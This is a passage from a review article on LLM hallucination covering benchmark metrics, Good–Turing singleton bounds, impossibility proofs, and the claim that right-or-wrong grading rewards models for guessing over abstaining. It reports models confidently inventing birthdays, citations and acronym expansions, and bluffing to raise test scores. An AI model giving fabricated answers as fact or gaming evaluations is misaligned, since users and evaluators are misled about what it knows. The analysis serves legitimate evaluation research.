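| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1% | 62.9% | 51.8% |

A model's rate in one world is a poor guide to its rate in another. Kimi K2.6 does fairly well in the grid but gets more than half the terminal questions wrong. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of question. In the grid, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what was in view and 25.3% of questions about the effects of actions. Its overall figure of 5.0% is low partly because the benchmark contains relatively few questions about effects. On uncertainty questions, the model was wrong 0.1% of the time in the grid and 23.1% in the terminal.

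The error rate also depended heavily on how the team presented a world. GPT-4o-mini got 18.8% of grid questions wrong when given a list of objects and 39.5% when given a map drawn in text characters, although the two sets of levels differed slightly. In a separate test on 31 grid levels, the team recorded routes through the game and asked questions along the way. GPT-5.5 was wrong 40.7% of the time when given each scene as static text and 27.4% when given the same scenes as steps in a running conversation.

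To test conflict policies, Liu and colleagues placed notice boards, a few of them false, in some levels and set the policy that direct observation overrides a board. They conclude that models consistently trust written statements over what they observe, and note that Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with an accurate board (42.0% wrong) than with none (28.4%). The full results for that level don't show a consistent pattern, so they are thin evidence that written statements mislead models in general. Of the 15 models, five did worse with the accurate board, eight did better and two did the same. When a false board replaced the accurate one, o3's error rate rose from 13.7% to 31.2%, as one would expect, but GPT-5.5's fell from 37.5% to 25.0%.

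The results on thinking are also mixed. In the grid, thinking raised the share of wrong answers about the effects of actions from 19.7% to 24.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus 4.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make up intermediate states. But GPT-5.5's share of wrong answers on those questions hardly changed with the amount of thinking, and in the terminal Sonnet 4.6's overall accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% with the most thinking. Comparisons between different models are even harder to interpret, because the thinking models had a budget of about 16,000 tokens while the others generally had 256.

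The benchmark fits the definition well in one important respect for the grid and chess, because software computes the right answers and nobody has to judge them. The terminal questions are less reliable because GPT-5.4 wrote them from records of the files and also scored them for clarity and difficulty, so some of the answers treated as correct could be wrong.

HalluWorld also treats every wrong answer as a hallucination, although the definition paper said it would not. One chess task asks for a legal move after a long game and counts an illegal move as a hallucination, though a move is an action and only implies a claim about the board. On some uncertainty questions, the right response is that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. A definite answer would then count as a hallucination even if it happened to be true in W, because the evidence available to the model could not establish it.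 That rule depends on V, which the formal definition leaves out of the truth function. The rule seems sensible, and perhaps the definition should include it.

### Wrong answers as a share of what?

HalluWorld divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions. Many tests of factual recall let the model decline to answer, which leaves several reasonable choices of denominator.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used test of this kind from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The questions cover law, health, business, software, science and the humanities, and require short, exact answers. The model gets no documents or tools, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. In Liu and colleagues' terms, W is a set of authoritative sources and V is empty.

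A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Three measures follow:

- Accuracy = correct / all questions
- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it doesn't get right. Artificial Analysis has not always used "hallucinate" in this sense. Its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, which compares incorrect answers with correct ones and does not use the hallucination rate.

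At that launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting ranked first on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67).

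These two figures give a hallucination rate. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions incorrectly. It did not answer 100 − 79 = 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Since the published figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer to about one in eight of these questions. Among the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained or answered in part. The two rates count the same wrong answers but divide them by different totals.

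The next table applies three denominators to five models. The first two models are from *HalluLens*, in which Bang and colleagues divided by the number of questions attempted. The next two are from the original AA-Omniscience. Unpublished figures are calculated from the published ones. The question sets differ, so only rows from the same test can be compared.

| Model and test | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
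|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, *HalluLens* | 43% | 45% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, *HalluLens* | 12% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (high), AA-Omniscience, 2025 | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, AA-Omniscience, 2025 | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 12% | 13% | 57% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku is only slightly worse than GPT-5 in the middle column, but in the right-hand column, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, GPT-5's figure is about three times Haiku's. Haiku declined many more questions, but the answers it gave were wrong at least as often as GPT-5's. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama is 18 percentage points in the middle column and 75 in the right-hand column.

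Under the right-hand measure, a model's hallucination rate can rise when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If its developers then train it to answer 30 of the abstained questions correctly, it still gives the same 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%. Something like this may explain Fable 5.2's figure. A model that answers most questions correctly has few left on which to abstain, and it may well be confidently wrong on those that remain.

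Partial answers also affect the rate. If the right figure is 24.8 and the model answers "25", the answer is graded partially correct. This adds nothing to the net score, but it gives a lower hallucination rate than a wrong answer would, because partial answers count in the denominator but not the numerator. Rounding is therefore the better strategy when a model might get the last digit wrong.

The line between the grades is not always clear. Under the grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published, "100.2 million" is correct when the expected answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when it is 28 million. An answer of "1.5" for software version 1.5.0 is incorrect. If a model says it doesn't know but names two people who could be the answer, the reply counts as not attempted, even if one of them is right. The choice of grading model, originally a version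 of Gemini 2.5 Flash and now GPT-5.6 Luna, could affect how such cases are graded. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed a slight rise in scores across several updated evaluations, including this one, to more robust grading.

### Why a model that mostly abstains can rank well

A model that abstains on every question gives no wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is zero and it would rank first on that measure. Its net score would also be 0, well below the current leader's 67, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a score of 0 would have placed fourth out of 36 models at launch. They add that no model came close to abstaining on every question, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of them.

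Artificial Analysis's current ranking by hallucination rate shows the effect in a milder form. Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) and Gemini 4 Argon (High) have the lowest rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%, and its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can't hold many facts, so it presumably got its low rate by declining most of the questions.

Artificial Analysis also combines many tests into a general "Intelligence Index", and AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of it. According to Artificial Analysis, 10 of those 15 percentage points come from accuracy and 5 come from one minus the hallucination rate. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so it would earn a third of the points available from AA-Omniscience.

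The net score handles abstention better, because it adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. A model gains on average by answering when its chance of being right is above 50%, and should abstain below that. The equal weights are a choice, though, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower the threshold to one in three. For a lawyer citing cases to a court, one invented decision surely does more harm than one correct citation does good, so the threshold should be much higher than 50%.

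This matters for choosing between the two leaders, because Fable 5.2 gives more right answers but also more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4% means that it answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. But its net score is no higher than 64, the third-best score listed. Together with its rate, this means its accuracy is at most about 66%, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. Researchers who study selective prediction report how many questions a model answers alongside its error rate on them, which would let users decide how many more wrong answers they would accept to get more right ones.

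## Why does training on text produce false statements?

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai when it could have said "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that such guesses begin in pretraining. To predict text well, a base model has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, because new text contains many of them. If nothing in its training separates the true ones from the false ones, it gives some of that probability to false statements and generates them.

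Their proof assumes error-free training text, and they expect the errors in real text to lead to more false statements. The proof does not depend on transformers or on writing one token at a time. One can rewrite any set of probabilities over whole documents as next-token probabilities, so, leaving aside the computation required, writing one token at a time makes no statistical difference. This holds even though a model that has already produced "Adam Kalai was born on" must continue with some date.

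A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free training set. Both predict new text poorly, though, so Kalai and colleagues have to show that errors follow from predicting well.

### A language model as a classifier

Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with judging them. They divide a set of plausible statements into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. The judging task, which they call "Is-It-Valid", is to label a statement as valid or not. With probability 1/2, the test item is a valid statement, drawn with the frequency it has in the training distribution. Otherwise, it is an error, with every error equally likely.

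A language model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, count the statement as labelled valid, and otherwise as labelled an error. The model's error rate when it generates text then satisfies:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
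- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model mislabels under this threshold.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ compares how often the model generates statements above the threshold with how often those same statements occur in the training distribution. It is the absolute difference between the two, and it measures miscalibration.

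The factor of 2 comes from the coin flip. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so when the model places an error above the threshold and thus mislabels it as valid, that error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The model can also mislabel a valid statement by placing it below the threshold. If δ is small, the model generates below-threshold statements about as often as they occur in the training distribution. At most |V| of these statements are valid, and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so valid statements can account for only a little of that output and the rest must be errors.

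Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Leaving abstention aside, one date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model labels every date as an error. It is wrong on the half of the test that shows the true date, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.73%.

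The bound can be much looser than this. If a model gives the true date a probability of 90% and spreads the rest evenly over the other dates, the threshold separates the true date from all the others. Then err_iiv is 0 and the bound falls below zero, even though the model is wrong one time in ten.

err_iiv is the error rate of a classifier made by thresholding the model's own probabilities at one particular value. The inequality does not rule out that another classifier, perhaps one that reads the model's activations, might recognise errors that these probabilities don't reveal.

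### Why pretraining makes δ small

The bound can be uninformative for a badly calibrated model. If a model always answered "3 July" for a person born in October, it would put all its probability on a statement that never occurs in the training text. Its δ would be 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing, although the model would always be wrong. A model that always abstains also has a large δ, unless abstentions are almost as common in the training text.

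Pretraining discourages both. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) over the text that actually occurs, so giving low probability to something true raises the loss sharply. For the model that is 90% sure of the true date, δ is 0.1, because its output is above the threshold 90% of the time and the training text is above it 100% of the time. Raising the probability of the true date would lower the loss, so training tends to raise it.

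Kalai and colleagues show that the same holds in general. They multiply the probability of every above-threshold statement by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. This assumes that the model can make roughly that adjustment, and it doesn't establish how close real training runs get to a minimum.

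The available evidence on real models is indirect. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show that the base model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right, and that the match worsened after reinforcement learning. But the theory requires calibration across every statement a model might generate, which is harder to achieve than calibration on a choice among A, B, C and D.

### Facts that appear once

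The inequality is useful only if we know something about err_iiv. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found a case where one can estimate the error rate by counting. They separate systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, from arbitrary ones, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, but it can't work out what Wilkins ate from a rule. If that fact isn't in the training text, the model can't distinguish it from thousands of similar statements that are false.

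The rate of error then depends on how many such facts the training text leaves out. Statisticians can estimate this with a method that originated with Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. This is because if we set aside any one of the 100, its species is missing from the other 99 exactly when it is one of those 20.

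Kalai and Vempala applied this Good–Turing estimate to facts. They proved that a model's hallucination rate is, with high probability, at least the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. The 2025 paper extends this to models that receive questions and can abstain. It defines the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with an actual answer, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%:

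err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and "min" is the smallest such number across the questions. The term with N accounts for random variation in which examples ended up in the training data. The theorem also assumes that each question's correct answer is random and independent of the others.

Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the second term is about 0.5 percentage points. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0. Its last column uses a companion result that gives an upper bound on the error rate of one simple calibrated model.

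| Training examples | Deduction for chance | Lower bound for any model | Ceiling for the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 points | None (below zero) | 61% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 8% | 21% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18% | 20% |

The theorem guarantees nothing with a thousand examples, but with a hundred million the lower and upper bounds are nearly equal, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach on facts of this kind.

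The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If 80 of 100 examples give the birthdays of ten celebrities and the other 20 each give the birthday of a different private person, the rate is 20%, even though two thirds of the people appear only once. Kalai and colleagues blur this distinction slightly when they summarize their result as saying that a base model should err on at least 20% of "birthday facts" if 20% of them appear once.

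The theorem does not require the model to err on the singletons themselves. The simple model in the last column memorises every answer it has seen, including those it saw once. Its errors all concern people missing from the training data, and the singletons only indicate how often a question will be about such a person.

For those missing people, the simple model abstains at exactly the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. This may be the most useful part of the account for understanding real base models. People who write about a birthday usually know it, and those who don't know it rarely write that they don't. A model that copies the frequencies of written text will therefore seldom abstain, whether or not it has learned the date.

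### Questions that a rule would settle

Models also make mistakes that a lack of facts can't explain. "DEEPSEEK" contains one D, but when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in the word, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7.

Kalai and colleagues think the model miscounts because it represents the task poorly. It receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, the data can't explain the difference.

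The Is-It-Valid reduction also covers this case. A trigram model, an old design, predicts each word from only the two words before it. If it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", it assigns each ending the same probability in both sentences, because both prompts end in "out of". No threshold on those probabilities can separate valid endings from invalid ones with more than 50% accuracy. When each question has one right answer among C choices, the generation error is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest classification error the design allows. Here C is 2 and the lowest classification error is 1/2, so the bound is 1/2. Any trigram model therefore gets at least half of these endings wrong, however much text it trains on.

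Some questions have a definite answer that no practical computation can find. If someone asks a model to decrypt a securely encrypted message without supplying the key, the model can only guess or abstain, whatever its design.

### Falsehoods in the training text

A model trained on real text also learns to repeat some of the false statements in it. Lin, Hilton and Evans called these errors "imitative falsehoods" and in 2021 released TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The largest models of the time were generally the least truthful, which would make sense if they had learned the misconceptions better. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has since reduced some of these errors, including conspiracy theories.

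Errors inherited from the training data need a different remedy from guesses. Asking the model for the same birthday several times showed that its answers varied, but a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it confidently and consistently, so the same test would not reveal the error. Cleaner training data would help with the myth, but it would not supply a birthday that is missing from the data.

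Ravichander and colleagues searched training data to find where model errors come from in *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark of about 11,000 prompts in nine areas, from programming to scientific references. The errors they traced had more than one source, and the paper sorts errors into three types. In Type A, the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong. In Type B, the training data contained the false claim, or a true one that the model took out of context. In Type C, the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false claim, and the model made something up.

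The singleton theorem predicts Type C errors, and Type B errors are imitative falsehoods. Type A errors are failures of recall. Neither explanation covers them, since the theorem allows a model to remember everything it has seen, so explaining them requires looking inside the model.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a different argument from Kalai and Vempala's and reach a much stronger conclusion. They define a "formal world" in which every input has exactly one correct output, given by a function that a computer could calculate. A model hallucinates if, however long it trains, it still gives the wrong output for at least one input.

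The proof uses diagonalisation, a method from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. It lists all the models in one numbered sequence and all possible questions in another. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, the proof defines the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all models up to that number. The correct answer to question 100, for example, differs from the answers of all of the first 100 models. Model 5 is therefore wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

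The proof is mathematically sound, but it defines the correct answers specifically to contradict the models. It doesn't show that birthdays, court decisions or capital cities form a function of that kind. Xu and colleagues extend the result to real models on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one. That supports the claim that models will fail at something, and they give real examples, such as listing every string of length n, which takes more time than current designs have once n is large. It doesn't explain the invented citations that people complain about. They concede that their theory leaves out hallucinations on problems a model could compute, and that their main theorem does not apply to models that receive outside knowledge.

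In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim that hallucination is inevitable and add an argument based on a real problem, deciding whether a program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every program. Suppose a model that always answers yes or no made only finitely many mistakes on such questions. A table could then store the corrections, and the model and table together would be the program that Turing proved impossible. So the model must make infinitely many mistakes. The proof works only if the model has to answer yes or no.

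Even infinitely many mistakes may not matter in practice. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many inputs, but hardly anyone would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) formalise this objection in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept a version of Xu and colleagues' theorem, but prove that a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, given enough good data and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. They conclude that diagonalisation cannot explain the hallucinations that trouble users, and that the cause must be the data or the algorithms.

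That seems right about diagonalisation, but "enough" data may be a very large amount. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of language or of the correct answers, so their guarantee can't rely on a model generalising from one fact to another. The guarantee is compatible with the singleton theorem, because if the set of facts is fixed, more data will eventually cover nearly everything people ask about, and the singleton rate will fall. Real training sets are far from that point for facts about private individuals.

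Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a counterexample. A system built from a question-and-answer database and a calculator answers the questions it can, such as the chemical symbol for gold or 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Their theorem implies that such a system, because it never hallucinates, must be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but an assistant doesn't have to predict text well. They therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable "only for base models".

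Xu and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but argue that one that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. The calculator shows why this claim is weak. A calculator can add numbers it has never processed before, and its answers are wrong only in a world where addition is defined differently.

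The drawback of the counterexample is that the system declines nearly everything. Two other lines of theory study this drawback. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), as summarised by Das and Srivastava (2026) in *Innovation*, considered a learner that sees valid examples from an unknown language and never gets feedback on its errors. Mathematicians have known since 1967 that such a learner cannot in general identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which everything new it generates is valid. According to Kalai and colleagues, this work and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

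A toy case shows the tension between avoiding invalid outputs and producing all the valid ones. Suppose the valid outputs are the multiples of some unknown whole number, and the examples so far are 12 and 30. The unknown number must divide both, so it is 1, 2, 3 or 6, and any multiple of 6 is valid in every case. But if the number is 2, a model that produces only multiples of 6 will never produce 4 or 8. If the model does produce 4, it will be wrong if the number is 3. More examples would settle this case, but the theorems concern languages for which no number of examples is enough.

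A model can stay with the multiples of 6 by abstaining. The theorems don't show how much it must leave unsaid in practice to avoid most errors. Post-training can make a model say less, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of grading models discourage this.

### Do models err more on rarer facts?

The singleton theorem is hard to test on commercial models because their training data is secret. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) built their own training data from a film database. Each fact was a row giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often facts repeated to produce sets of 10,000 training examples with different singleton rates. They then trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, and counted how many generated rows were false.

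The share of false rows rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% when no fact was a singleton to about 50% when all of them were. A rise to 50% rather than 100% is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the bound, and miscalibration also increased with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied too much between models and datasets to use as a formula.

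The theorem also implies that a less calibrated model could hallucinate less, which was tested by repeating some training examples. Counting about 6% of the examples twice cut false rows by half in some cases. Four small transformers were then fine-tuned on invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. The same late repetition increased hallucination in two sizes of GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots. Repetition helped GPT-2 only at the start of training, where it cut hallucination by 8% to 10%. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the models.

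These reductions concern free generation, in which the model selects what to write about. Repetition makes it more confident about some facts, so it writes about those more often and about facts it has learned poorly less often. Accuracy on direct questions, such as one about a named person's birthday, hardly changed, so a user who needs a particular fact would gain little.

In tests of commercial models, other researchers have used citations to estimate how often a paper appears in the training data. Kalai and Vempala had predicted that there would be no statistical need for models to invent references, because most publications appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' web pages. They suggested limited model capacity as another possible cause.

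Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them, counting both invented and missing names as errors. Error rates were above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones, with the same pattern across all three models and all eight disciplines. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in computer science, where GPT-4.1 reproduced references almost word for word once a paper had more than about 1,000 citations. Both studies asked for answers in a fixed format with no explanations, which left the models little or no room to abstain, so the error rates for obscure papers are probably higher than ordinary users would see.

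Rarity clearly matters in these results, but perhaps not for the reason the theorem gives, which is that the fact was missing from the model's training data. Zhong and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test and concluded that the models had mostly learned who wrote the obscure papers but could not retrieve the names. This agrees with Kalai and Vempala's view that invented references need another explanation.

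By contrast, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented a code for it when asked for the standard numerical one. But the paper counted concepts in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not in training data. A common illness may appear often in medical writing while its code almost never does, and the models had to recall the code.

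### Are all unseen statements equally doubtful?

Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes what they call regularity, meaning that, given the training data, every statement the model hasn't seen is equally likely to be true. It also assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, that the training text has no errors, and that the model writes without a prompt. The last two simplifications probably make the bound too low, if anything, since errors in the text and unusual prompts should add hallucinations. Regularity, by contrast, leaves the model no way to guess which unseen statements are more likely to be true.

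Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. If there are a million unseen statements for every true one, then under their version of the assumptions, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of what the model newly generates is false. The model can avoid hallucinating only by never generating anything new. Predicting poorly doesn't help, because the result no longer depends on calibration. More training data doesn't help either if the innovation rate stays the same.

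In simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. However, an output counted as a hallucination if a judge thought it couldn't be a review, which measures coherence more than truth.

The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, since one unseen date is as likely as another, but it is wrong for much of what people ask models to do. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that it leaves essentially no room for discovery, because a discovery is a true statement that was not in the training data. Yet models have recently contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and to a blow-up solution of the Navier–Stokes equations. Kalai and Vempala could answer that mathematics consists of systematic facts, which their theorem does not cover.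 Uzunoglu and colleagues think that many discoveries fall between arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, and systematic ones, because they are informed guesses that the evidence supports but does not settle.

They therefore divide unseen statements into a small "frontier" of plausible candidates and a much larger remainder to which the old assumption still applies. On the frontier, a model produces discoveries and hallucinations in a fixed ratio. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for every hallucination, and if the chance is 10%, it makes one discovery for every nine hallucinations.

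Facts that appear only once in the training data (singletons) also indicate how much the data leaves out, including discoveries as well as errors. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two families to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results that appeared after the models' training data ended. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more correct proposals. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated, and Miao and Kearns used repetition to reduce hallucination. Losing possible discoveries matters little for a model that writes biographies, but a chemist looking for new materials might prefer the model that makes more mistakes.

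## Why do hallucinations survive later training?

Pretraining leads a base model to guess, and post-training doesn't always stop this. The DeepSeek-V3 that gave three wrong birthdays had already been through post-training, and newer assistants make the same kind of mistake. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*) asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

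Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. Other researchers blame facts in the fine-tuning data that are new to the model, the rewards used to train reasoning, or the preferences of the people who rate answers. All of these explanations could be true at once, but they call for different remedies.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

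Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a test question is about Adam Kalai's birthday, and the model has no information about the date. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing earns about 0.003 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns zero.

Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. If at least one possible answer counts as correct, the model must give some candidate a chance above zero, so guessing that candidate has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero. The result also covers models that can search the web, because guessing is still the better choice when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues also point out that some real questions have no answer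 anyone can find, so more knowledge would not entirely remove the incentive to guess.

Using this result to explain the hallucinations of real assistants is harder, because a test score doesn't by itself change a model's weights. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, so choices that raise the scores tend to survive. That is plausible, and three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI, where they could have seen it happen. But they infer this from the incentive and don't trace how it shaped any particular model. Santosh Vempala, the fourth, described the 2025 work in a talk as "entirely theoretical".

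### Ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues looked at four prominent leaderboards, which together use ten tests, to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine of the tests use it and give no credit for abstaining. These nine include GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields) and SWE-bench (fixing faults in real software).

The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply gets 3 or 4 under its instructions if it doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 if it is "fair" but may contain factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score below a false answer. Language models also grade several of the other tests, and they sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

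Ten tests make a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some of the tests also have little to do with facts. IFEval, for example, checks whether a text follows instructions such as "do not use any commas", and it is unclear what abstaining would mean there. Blaming such tests for an invented birthday assumes that a habit of always answering carries over from one kind of task to another.

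Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and for most models the error was above 70%. Kalai and colleagues don't think reporting calibration error solves the problem, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

### Charging for wrong answers

Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the question itself and instruct the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

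If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher, so the model gains by answering exactly when its confidence exceeds the target. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, as in an ordinary test. The table gives the average score for answering.

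| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The September 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. At that penalty, the break-even confidence is two-thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would gain by answering even though the instructions require it to abstain. The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, uses 3.

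Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in some Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the penalty. Otherwise no single model can be best under every possible penalty, because a low one favors models that guess more and a high one favors models that abstain more. They want to build these penalties into the tests that developers already care about, since a separate hallucination test can't outweigh the many others that reward guessing.

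They concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A good result would show that a model can adjust to stakes it has been told about, but not what it does when a user asks for someone's birthday without stating a threshold.

### What happens when models know the penalty?

The 2026 paper tests some of this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one comparison, two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, answered the questions first as written, and then with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

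| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

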